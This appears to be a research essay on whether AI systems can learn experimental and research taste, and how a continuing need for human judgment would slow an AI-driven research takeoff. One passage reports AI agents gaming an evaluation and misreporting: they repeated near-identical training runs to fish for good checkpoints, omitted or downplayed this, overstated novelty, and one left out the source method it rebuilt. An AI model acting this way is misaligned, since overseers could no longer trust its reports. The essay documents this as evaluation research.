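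If each experiment were a thousand times larger, an attempt would use 40,000 H100-hours and cost $100,000, and the whole training run would cost $1.6 billion. The original $1.6 million would pay for 16 attempts, which is a single training step. Finishing the run in seven months would take 128,000 GPUs. Running every idea 63 times would raise the total cost to about $100 billion.

A company can afford to train on either a huge number of small experiments or a few large ones. Small experiments are good for learning general habits, such as checking how noisy the results are, but some of the gains they show will disappear in larger models.

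### Learning to predict results

One way to run fewer experiments is to train a model to predict their results. Past experiments already have known results, so each one can become a practice question that takes seconds instead of days. A good predictor can then screen ideas or supply the reward for a model that proposes them.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built the first benchmark for such predictions. They collected pairs of methods that the same paper had compared on at least three benchmarks, and labeled the method that won on more of them as better. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 others, each with at least one method published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended. The model could also search earlier papers.

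The model's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 77% with training. An answer counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the two ideas was reversed, so 51.9% may slightly understate the untrained model's ability. Training the model to write out its reasoning first didn't help, probably because the reasoning in its training examples was poor.

On 45 harder pairs about language models, the system was right on 29 (64.4%) and the majority vote of five experts was right on 22 (48.9%). With so few pairs, the size of the lead is uncertain. Choosing the best expert on each topic with hindsight raises the experts' score to 60%. The system also scored 63.6% on unpublished projects, which it couldn't have read about.

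The labels are measured results, so they are closer to an outcome reward than to citations. But like citations, they leave out ideas that nobody published.

Later work has reduced the compute needed for prediction. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small trained models matched or beat frontier models at predicting research success, though the paper doesn't establish how much they would improve idea generation. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that predicts what a machine learning program will output, including how it might fail, and costs far less to run than large general models.

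Current models have also become useful predictors without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose changes to solutions for eight machine learning tasks, then predict the results. Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction of the effect right 82% of the time. Its predictions shared 49% of their variation with the actual results (R² = 0.49). It underestimated large effects, predicting about 1.2 units of change where the real change was 2.

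Bansal and colleagues estimate that picking the idea predicted to do best captures √R² of the gain from the best idea, or 70% for Opus 5.5. By the same calculation, the single noisy run in the example with 16 ideas captures 45%. A good prediction can therefore be more useful than a noisy run for choosing an idea. But half the proposals in the study were meant to make the score worse, and predicting which idea will work is probably harder when all of them are meant to improve it.

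### When the predictor supplies the reward

Lin and colleagues estimate that running 25,600 proposals at 45 hours each on B200 GPUs would cost more than $16 million. Their experiments were smaller, at about $200 each, so running that many would have cost about $5 million. Instead, they ran 200 experiments and predicted most results, spending about $56,000 including training.

Without new real experiments, their predictor became worse than chance. Yang and colleagues explain mathematically why this can happen. Random errors in predicted rewards partly average out, but a systematic error limits performance no matter how long training continues. Their smaller agent reached an average leaderboard percentile of 12.9 when trained on predictions alone, 15.2 with real results, and 16.4 with predictions corrected by a small number of real results.

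*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) warns that when an agent scores higher after learning to predict results, the gain may come from other effects of the extra training rather than from correct predictions. Jaffe and Sherburn found that prediction improved much more slowly than experimental taste as a whole.

### Judging unfinished work

Another remedy is to train a critic, like the second model in PPO, to predict a project's final score while the project is still unfinished. Training can then credit each decision according to whether the predicted score rose or fell after it.

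A critic can reuse what it learned from other attempts, but it tends to fail when the final outcome is far away, which is where research needs it most. In *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), a critic became worse at ranking actions the further they were from the outcome, and was close to guessing for the most distant ones. The method in *FOCUS* (2026) improves the critic by restarting unfinished attempts from the points where seeing the result should teach it most. This works for tasks that take minutes, but in research each restart could require weeks of further experiments.

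Researchers often run a small pilot instead. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues tested this in *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), using an agent that wrote 15 candidate solutions at a time but could run only one in full. Choosing at random gave an average score of 0.684. When a language model chose after reading the code and earlier results, the score rose to 0.711, and when it could also run small pilots, it rose to 0.729. Running every candidate and keeping the best on the validation set would have given 0.748, so the model with pilots achieved about 70% of the possible improvement over random choice.

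The pilots used some of the agent's 24 hours and slowed it down at first, but the guided agent still matched the unguided agent's final score in about 15 hours. Forecasting runs from their early results and stopping those that look poor could save more time. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests that decision separately, because most benchmarks for research agents score only the final product.

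### Reusing old research logs

AI companies already have records of many thousands of experiments, including failures that never appeared in papers. These records are valuable because the experiments were expensive to run, but the results can be reused for almost nothing. For example, the 2,653 experiments in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* took 171,862 H100-hours, or about $430,000 at $2.50 an hour.

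In one test, a model had to choose 3 of 16 proposed changes to a language model's training. Showing it 244 records from other language models roughly halved the gain it lost by missing the best proposal. Over eight rounds of choosing and running experiments, records from other language models raised the best gain by 11.6%, compared with 15.8% for records from the same language model.

Old results can also mislead, so they are most useful to a system that can tell when they don't apply. The optimizer Muon had helped in most of the other settings, so a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of it would help a model called Nanochat. The variant made Nanochat worse, because Nanochat's standard recipe already used Muon. A language model given no old results predicted the loss almost exactly.

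### Three routes to better taste

In the debate over *AI 2027*, some readers doubted that AI systems would learn to choose experiments as soon as they could implement them. To choose better experiments than people do, a system needs at least one of three advantages:

- It can observe many more experiments.
- It can learn more from each one.
- It can make up for weak taste by thinking much longer.

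AI systems can clearly learn from more experiments than human researchers can, at least when the experiments are small. Copies of a model can share all their data, whereas a company's researchers keep much of their experience in their heads. But the company's staff may have seen more large experiments than the company could afford to run for a new model to learn from. Research logs and interviews could pass on some of that experience, though people usually learn more by doing research than by reading about it.

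Learning more from each experiment seems to help most where models can look up relevant results. Claude Opus 5 ranked proposed changes to one small language model. With little reasoning and no experiment records, its rankings had a correlation of 0.609 with the real results. Maximum reasoning raised this only to 0.648, but 320 records, from roughly $14,000 worth of experiments, raised it to 0.892 with no extra reasoning. The weakest of 13 models with records also beat the strongest without them.

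Longer thinking helps more in some other tests. In Bansal and colleagues' study, it raised Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 to 0.49, which by their formula raises the captured gain from 59% to 70%. Longer thinking also more than doubled Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier on TasteVal. The returns probably diminish, because more thinking can't supply a fact that nobody has observed. A very fast system might still make a lot of progress by doing the equivalent of years of human thinking between experiments.

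That limit is the basis of the argument that exploration can't be skipped. However well a system reasons, it has to try things to learn how an unfamiliar part of the world behaves. Kimi K3, an open-weight model in Prime Intellect's study, used a small simulation to make one step of an optimizer almost mathematically ideal, but in real training the error rose slightly, from 3.287 to 3.289. A perfect simulation would have revealed this, but building one would require already knowing how real training behaves.

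The argument shows that a system needs some real experiments, but not that it needs many. Lin and colleagues ran theirs in four batches, including the initial records, instead of waiting for new results at each training step. If 200 experiments were also enough at $100,000 each, they would cost $20 million instead of $1.6 billion. If each batch took a month, the experiments would take four months, whereas waiting a month for results at each of 1,000 training steps would take 83 years. Nobody has shown that a predictor would stay accurate with so few results from experiments that large.

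## Whether skill at experiments extends to choosing problems

However many experiments a system learns from, someone first has to decide what they are for. Lin and colleagues, for instance, wrote all 50 of their tasks and chose how to score them. Rewards are easiest to build when people have already supplied the problem and the measure of success, and most of the evidence that training on results improves taste comes from such tasks. If the skill doesn't carry over to more open-ended work, people will still have to choose the problems even as systems get better at solving them.

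Some of it should carry over, because choosing a problem involves a forecast about experiments. Roughly,

value of a problem = chance of solving it × worth of the answer

A system that has seen many ideas succeed and fail should be good at estimating an idea's chance of success. But it learns little from experiments about what an answer is worth, except where the answer is itself a better score. Suppose one problem offers a 50% chance of an answer worth 2 units, and another offers a 10% chance of an answer worth 20. The second has twice the expected value (2 versus 1), but a system that had only learned to estimate the odds would pick the first.

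Researchers published several tests relevant to this question in the second half of 2026. The tests range from giving the agent a problem, working code and a running score to giving it little more than the name of a field.

### Inventing a method for a given problem

The agents in *FrontierCS 2* (2026) get the most help. Each of the 48 tasks starts from a computer science paper and its released code. The researchers delete the paper's contribution from the code and ask an agent to beat it. The agent can submit a change at any time and get a score back, although the final grade comes from hidden tests. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 12 agents, passed 58% of its runs. Since the papers were already public, some models may have read the deleted solutions.

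Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tried to rule that out. In InnovationEval, their evaluation for Epoch AI, an agent must invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen. They chose *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). SDPO shows the model its attempt again along with feedback, such as an error message, and recalculates how probable each token should have been. Training then moves the model toward those revised probabilities. The method needs no extra attempts and provides information about every token, whereas GRPO gives a single score for the whole program, which doesn't show which line made it crash.

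GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They had to come up with a method, implement it, analyze the results and keep going until they beat a strong existing baseline or gave up. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training, so in the same amount of time it achieved only 15%. Sol seems to have got this gain by copying older methods it had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

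Their write-ups were more positive. When progress stalled, both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also presented the methods as newer than the models' own reasoning showed them to be.

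GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out while Owen and Bye were finishing the work, were probably trained on the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO, but never mentioned SDPO in its write-up. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but stopped after several negative experiments. Neither matched the original, and neither did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper.

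So some of the shortfall comes from execution rather than ideas. Fable 5.1's failure looks more like a lapse of taste, though, because it had a method known to work but gave more weight to a few bad results.

The standard is also tougher than it looks, because it is a paper that succeeded. Many human teams must have tried to improve on GRPO that year and found nothing worth publishing, so a typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might also score close to zero. One paper is also a very small sample. Still, the agents had a clear problem and a clear metric, and they failed at inventing a solution.

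### Deciding what to measure

FrontierML, which the startup Synthetic Sciences released in November 2026, gives agents no running score. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), agents have 12 hours and access to H100 GPUs to work on each of 25 open problems in machine learning, such as pre-training a language model without backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's weights. They must devise their own measures of progress and decide how much to trust them. At the end, a hidden evaluation scores the model or method they submit.

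Claude Fable 5.2, a newer Anthropic model, had the highest average normalized score of the five models tested, at 0.523. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came next. No model reached what Synthetic Sciences calls the high-performance level on any problem. Without human scores, it is hard to know whether a good researcher would reach that level in 12 hours. Still, the result fits TasteVal's test with a hidden score, where Claude Opus 5.0 seemed to lose about half its efficiency.

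Outcome rewards may still be able to teach agents to decide what to measure. A developer could train agents on problems like these, show them no score while they work, and reward them at the end for their result on a hidden test. An agent that picked a misleading measure would do badly. This would stay at degree (c), because people would still choose the problem and the hidden test. But it would exercise a part of taste that training with a visible score leaves out.

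### Answering an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the score. They asked researchers with two unpublished papers under submission to NeurIPS to write out a central question from each. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given a different kind of data.

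An agent then had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU time and full access to the web to write a paper worthy of a top conference. The original researchers graded the result as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent follows the original study without seeing it. The agent can't have memorized the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

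The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering by themselves apart from one bug in their software. They fixed broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the paper on personas scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections. From the logs, the researchers identified five recurring failures:

- poor judgment about how good publishable research has to be
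- uncreative responses to flaws in the research design
- failure to back out of dead ends
- poor awareness of time and budget
- drift away from the instructions

The original researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small datasets that were synthetic or hand-picked, and took the negative results at face value. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, a conclusion that one of the original researchers called "a huge leap".

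Both agents tested their most ambitious hypothesis first, which made weak tests especially harmful. Suppose a bold hypothesis and a modest one are both true, but a small experiment has a 30% chance of confirming the bold one and a 90% chance of confirming the modest one. An agent that tests the bold one first and moves on whenever a test fails will end up with the modest one 63% of the time (0.7 × 0.9). With three or four hypotheses to work through, it will usually end up with a dull one. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, noticed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

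The agents also made poor use of good advice. They could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if AI reviewers can judge research better than agents can produce it, their verdicts could serve as a reward for training. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts.

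Some of the five failures don't reflect poor taste. Both papers ran past the page limit, and both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. A program can check for both problems, so ordinary training should be able to fix them. Knowing when a negative result is too weak to justify dropping an idea is more central to experimental taste, and developers could train that skill on problems where they already know the idea works.

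Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only two papers, that the graders knew an AI had written the work, and that the graders had already answered the research question in their own way. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. But beforehand, twelve of the coauthors gave a median probability of 30% that an agent would earn at least a weak acceptance, so failure did not seem certain. Repeating one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all the same failures. That agent did find a suitable real-world dataset, but it spent its whole model budget in just over two days.

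Even here, people supplied the question. A shadow evaluation tests whether an agent can work without a score, which is only part of what choosing problems requires.

### Choosing the question

Hall and Myers tested the choice of question directly, though in political science. They asked 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose causal studies of American politics. Each model wrote 15 proposals after seeing summaries of 22 papers by the political economist James Snyder. Language models and PhD candidates compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which were which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly, and which question would teach more about American politics if nobody knew the answer yet.

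GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Almost every model released before 2026 did worse than Snyder, and almost every model released since has done better. The older models tended to compare states that had a policy with states that didn't, while the newer ones look for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule creates comparable groups. But the graders often found the questions behind these excellent designs much less valuable than Snyder's.

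The human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better, but that doesn't necessarily contradict the overall result. If two graders each prefer Snyder's question 65% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, they will agree on 54.5% of pairs (0.65² + 0.35²), barely more than chance. Snyder would still win clearly over hundreds of comparisons. The disagreement does mean that a single rating carries very little information, so ratings of this kind are a poor reward. Baig and colleagues found that safety researchers also lacked consistent agreement before they discussed their ratings.

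Hall and Myers wonder whether people value a research question partly because a person came up with it. The graders didn't know who had written what, so that can't be the whole explanation unless the style revealed the source. A simpler explanation is that the comparison was uneven. The field had already picked out Snyder's highly cited papers as answers to good questions, but the models' questions hadn't been selected in that way.

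*IdeaTaste*, which compares AI proposals with papers published in 2026 in four areas of computer science, seems to suggest the opposite. A language model split each idea into five parts, including its problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and another checked which parts matched a published paper. The agents reached only 18% of the benchmark's human level, which is how well the 2026 papers match one another. *IdeaTaste* concludes that the agents' main weakness is in turning directions into concrete approaches, rather than in finding directions.

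That conclusion depends a good deal on how much help the agents had. These are the shares of 2026 papers on automated research that found a match, when agents knew only which area they were working in:

| Source of the match | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 19.1% | 38.3% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.0% | 15.0% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 3.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

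Models' approaches rarely match those in human papers, but human papers rarely match each other's approaches either. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached about 6% of the human level on approaches and only 11% on problems, so the problems it chose were already far from those the field studies.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash also kept choosing the same tasks. In a larger run with as many proposals as there were human papers, it worked on 36 different tasks when left to choose, while the human papers covered 200. The number rose to 125 when a program assigned each agent a topic, drawn in proportion to how common it was in the literature, and to 192 when agents could also look up each other's earlier proposals. This narrowness is therefore fairly easy to fix without taste, though even the widest-ranging agents covered only about half of the community's combinations of task and method.

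However, matching is a doubtful measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most ideas. Eleven reviewers rated a sample of 192 papers and proposals without knowing their source. But Llama 4 Scout's proposals averaged only 22.5 out of 100 overall, the lowest of any model, while the published papers averaged 49.5. Perhaps generic proposals match more often because they resemble more papers.

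Reviewers gave the AI proposals average ratings of 45 for contribution and 50 for expected success, compared with 54 and 71 for the papers. The larger deficit was in the chance of success, which is the part of the formula above that training on experiment results ought to improve. The comparison favors the papers, because they described work that was already finished and known to have succeeded.

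Hall and Myers found that models paired good study designs with weaker questions, while *IdeaTaste* found plausible directions with weak approaches. Much of this difference could come from which models were tested. None of the six in *IdeaTaste* was among the strongest available. Hall and Myers included the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the older models in their study were also bad at design. If the choice of models does explain the difference, skill at designing studies has improved quickly, and choosing questions is the remaining weakness.

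### A lasting gap or a lag

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. They argue that an agent can improve a score step by step, but has no similar measure of progress when it chooses hypotheses, decides what evidence would settle a question or recognizes that it should start again. Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on the shadow evaluations. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that researchers often can't tell right away whether they have succeeded.

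The strongest models of late 2026 still show a gap. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, but thought it unlikely that Mythos could fully automate AI research and development. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of general ability.

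Showing that the gap is growing would require measuring open-ended work at several dates, but the shadow evaluations so far come from a single summer. They also used models that newer ones have overtaken. Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote both rejected papers, scored slightly below the experts on TasteVal, while Claude Opus 5.5 has clearly passed them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with stronger models. If these models also settle on a weak idea within hours, despite being better at choosing experiments, the case for a lasting gap will be much stronger.

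The longest series, from Hall and Myers, looks more like a lag than a strict divide between checkable and open-ended work. For nearly two years, models made little progress against Snyder's designs, and then within months they were beating them. No program can check the design of a political science study, so the models became good at it without a score for that skill. This is the best evidence against a strict divide, but it doesn't show that the models learned this from experiment results, because the companies don't disclose what they train on.

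It also suggests that a better dividing line is whether experts agree on a standard. Social scientists largely agree on what makes a study design convincing, and textbooks explain it at length, but they agree much less on what makes a question important. A model can learn an agreed standard from text and practice even if no program can apply it, but where experts disagree, it is unclear what the model should learn. That would explain why study design improved before the choice of questions. If so, even models that are excellent at experiments would be slow to improve at judging importance.

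The prospects are somewhat better for AI research aimed at more capable systems than for political science. The value of an answer in such research depends partly on whether it improves models, which developers can measure, though slowly and expensively. The difficulty with inventing methods may also be temporary. Owen and Bye believe that recent models score far better on their task than models from a year earlier would have, and anyone who can afford the GPUs can turn a task like theirs into a reward.

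Nobody can do the same with shadow evaluations, because each one needs an unpublished paper and experts willing to spend days grading. Even evaluating two papers takes a lot of work, and training on thousands isn't feasible unless an AI reviewer can replace the experts. As the work becomes more open-ended, there are fewer trustworthy rewards, and developers have to rely more on skills carrying over from tasks that are easier to score.

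### Better taste that looks wrong

Most of these tests use human choices as the standard. *IdeaTaste* counts matches with published papers, Hall and Myers used people and language models as judges, and Kirgis and colleagues asked researchers to grade rival answers to their own questions. A system whose taste was better than people's but different could fail all three. InnovationEval, FrontierML and *FrontierCS 2* don't have this flaw, because any method that worked well enough would pass, however odd it looked, but people chose the problems in all of them.

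*IdeaTaste* partially checks whether some AI proposals were good ideas that the field had overlooked. Half of the AI proposals its reviewers read had no counterpart among the human papers. The reviewers gave these an average of 47 out of 100 for expected success, compared with 54 for proposals that matched a paper. The unusual proposals therefore seem to have been worse on average, rather than ahead of their time.

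Rare exceptions have little effect on an average, though. The reviewers saw 48 unmatched proposals. If one such proposal in 50 were outstanding, there would be a 38% chance (0.98⁴⁸) that the sample contained none. If it did contain one, the reviewers might have marked it down for the same reasons people hadn't tried it. They also correctly guessed the source of 86% of the AI proposals, which may have influenced their ratings.

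This objection doesn't apply to the papers in the shadow evaluations. The agents began with much the same hypotheses as the human researchers, and the graders rejected the agents' papers for weak evidence, not for strange ideas.

The obvious way to find out whether an unpopular idea is good is to try it. A developer could test a few hundred proposed training methods that reviewers disliked and count how many beat the baseline. New research questions are harder to judge this way, because an experiment can answer the question, but people may take years to find out whether the answer was worth having.

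## How far a remaining need for human judgment would slow a takeoff

If it takes years to find out whether a research question was worth answering, AI companies may have to keep relying on people to choose problems. How much that would slow a takeoff depends mostly on whether people can give their judgments once or must keep giving them.

### A stock of judgments or a flow

People produce expert ratings and citations once, and a company can reuse them in training as often as it likes. Collecting them can delay the start of a takeoff, but it doesn't limit how fast research goes afterward. If a company spends three months gathering ratings, its takeoff starts at most three months later.

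A flow is judgment that each new piece of research needs, such as a person's decision about which problem to work on next. Suppose people must do a share h of the work at their old pace, while AI does the rest s times faster. Then

speedup = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

If h is a tenth, a project that used to take 100 days still needs 10 days of human work, so even infinitely fast AI can't make research more than 10 times faster. The table also shows the speedup when s is 30, the speed Kokotajlo and Lifland gave their superhuman coder.

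| Share of the work people must do | Speedup if AI does the rest 30 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.9 | 2 |
| A quarter | 3.6 | 4 |
| A tenth | 7.7 | 10 |
| A fiftieth | 19 | 50 |

Problem selection alone probably belongs near the bottom of the table, because researchers do it rarely. If a team spends one week choosing a problem and 25 weeks working on it, automating everything but the choice could speed it up at most 26-fold. Choosing and interpreting experiments takes up much more of a researcher's time, but AI systems are already good at that.

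Waiting for people slows research most when experiments are short. If an agent waits eight hours for a person's answer after each experiment, a 40-hour experiment takes 20% longer, but a one-hour experiment takes nine times as long.

People may also have to keep supplying new ratings if the old ones go out of date. Lin and colleagues' predictor became worse than chance during training until they gave it new experiment results, and a reward model built on human ratings could fail in the same way. Suppose people need four weeks to refresh the ratings after each advance that would once have taken a year. If research went more than 13 times as fast (52 ÷ 4), the next advance would arrive before they had finished.

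### Early and late in a takeoff

A tenfold cap on AI's speedup of research would hardly slow the start of a takeoff. In the 2025 forecast, the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher would typically take humans alone about four years, and AI speeds up progress 5-fold at the start of the step and 25-fold at the end. If the speedup grows by a constant percentage with each unit of work, the step takes about 0.40 years. With the cap, it takes 0.48 years, about a month longer.

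The limit matters much more later in a takeoff. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that a "superintelligent" researcher would speed up progress 250-fold, fitting ten years of ordinary progress into about two weeks. If the speedup were limited to tenfold, the same progress would take a year.

A company could also let AI choose the problems instead of waiting for people, and accept worse choices. Suppose this halves the value of each project but raises the speed from 7.7 to 30 times the old pace. The company would then make progress 15 times as fast as it used to, almost twice as fast as if it waited. So a need for human judgment slows capabilities research only if AI's choices are much worse than people's, or if the company decides to wait anyway. In safety research, bad choices may go unnoticed until after deployment, as Bowkis and colleagues warn, so a company could drop human judgment there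 without seeing any harm at first.

### TasteVal's trend in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model does not include human judgment as a permanent input, because AI systems in the model replace the researchers whose taste they surpass. If AI were slow to learn problem selection, the model would represent this as slower growth in AI's research taste.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested what their measurements of experimental taste would do to the model's forecasts. In Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026, taste doubles with about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They replaced this with the 4.6 points they had measured since December 2025 and ran 10,000 simulations:

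| | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

They describe these results as naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The results depend on several assumptions:

- The trend since December 2025 continues.
- Taste improves as fast in frontier research, with its large parallel experiments, as on tasks with one GPU and a quick, clean score.
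- Problem selection, which TasteVal doesn't measure, improves at the same rate as experimental taste.
- Kokotajlo's other settings are right.

The assumption about problem selection is the most doubtful, since Hall and Myers found that models improved much faster at designing studies than at choosing questions. The forecast also depends heavily on it. Suppose taste is an equal mix, on a logarithmic scale, of experimental taste and problem selection. If problem selection doubles only every 15.7 points, as experimental taste did before December 2025, the mix doubles about every 7.1 points. That is close to the 8 points Kokotajlo assumed, so most of the change in the forecast would disappear. If problem selection didn't improve at all, the mix would double every 9.2 points, and the forecast would be slower than Kokotajlo's.

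Even for experimental taste alone, the measurement is loose. Its 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's 8.

Lifland's own forecasts allow for a shortage of data, and that data could include expert judgments if nothing else can teach taste. In December 2025 he set his median date for the automated coder about a year and a half later than the model's because of this risk and possible errors in the model.

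But he expected a faster takeoff, raising the chance of superintelligence within three years of the automated coder from 43% to 60%, largely because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy. That makes sense if the missing data is something companies need to collect before the takeoff starts. If research needed a continuing supply of expert judgments, the takeoff would be slower too.

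### When progress sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human researchers, chips or other outside inputs. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research produces better algorithms. This loop sustains itself if

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

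Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put the response of capability to better algorithms at about 6.5, based on how scores on the Epoch index rise with training compute. The response of research effort therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that each extra point on the index (the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8) has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

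To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, one straightforward reading is that Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff got four hours of work done in every hour. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped with engineering tasks. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold; reaching it would have required almost a twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high, but they find that the return per point has been rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining soon.

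### Adding taste, and then people

In that calculation, better AI speeds up research only by making AI researchers more productive. Jaffe and Sherburn added the effect of better taste, which makes each experiment more valuable. If taste doubles every 4.6 points, the value of experimental compute rises by 0.151 per point on a logarithmic scale (ln 2 ÷ 4.6). Under their assumptions,

response of research effort = γ × share of spending on AI researchers + 0.151 × share of spending on experiments

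Here γ measures how much more work AI researchers do, on the same compute, when the model improves. Estimates run from 0.15 to 0.3.

Suppose γ is 0.25, and a fully automated lab divides its spending equally between AI researchers and experiments. The response is about 0.20, and multiplying by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 1.3, so progress sustains itself. Without the taste term, the strength would be only 0.8, and progress would fade.

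Spending on people doesn't strengthen the loop, because a better model doesn't make people any better at their part of the work. If a third of the budget goes to people and the lab divides the rest equally, the loop strength falls from 1.3 to about 0.87. With these numbers, the loop stops sustaining itself once more than about 23% of spending goes to people. Jaffe and Sherburn found that when a third goes to people, the loop sustains itself only if γ is in the upper half of its range and experiments take no more than about 30% of spending.

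With a loop strength below 1, progress could still be fast, but it would lose speed unless the company kept adding chips or staff, which companies are doing.

The calculation could also underestimate a human bottleneck because it assumes fixed shares of spending. If AI labor becomes cheap while good judgment stays scarce, the few people who have that judgment may take a growing share of the budget.

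Cunningham and colleagues also describe growth spurts, in which AI speeds up only part of the work. If two processes each use half of a company's training compute, eliminating one's compute use only doubles overall efficiency, and further progress depends on the other. Something similar could happen if AI's research taste improved only where results are easy to check. Training methods that can be scored clearly would improve quickly for a while, and then progress would depend on research directions that people still had to choose.

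### How fast research goes with people in charge

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far of how much AI can speed up research while people still direct it. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal benchmark scores, training compute and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

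The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

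Doubling the rate of AI capability growth implies a much larger speedup in research labor. Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate, assuming they used to provide between half and two-thirds of the growth and compute keeps growing at the old rate. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

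Better algorithms require both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute hasn't sped up, making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times faster requires labor to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra suggests that the current figure may be about 10. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

By the formula at the start of this section, labor can speed up tenfold only if people still do no more than a tenth of the total work at their old pace. So if Cotra is right, either research already needs little human judgment, or AI is also helping people judge faster.

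Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives AI less of the credit. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. Counting that extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

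Suppose software progress is 2.5 times as fast as before. With no extra R&D compute, labor would have to be about 5.3 times as productive, so people could still do at most 19% of the work at their old pace. If the company had twice as much R&D compute as it otherwise would, labor would only have to be 3 times as productive, and people could still do up to a third of the work at their old pace.

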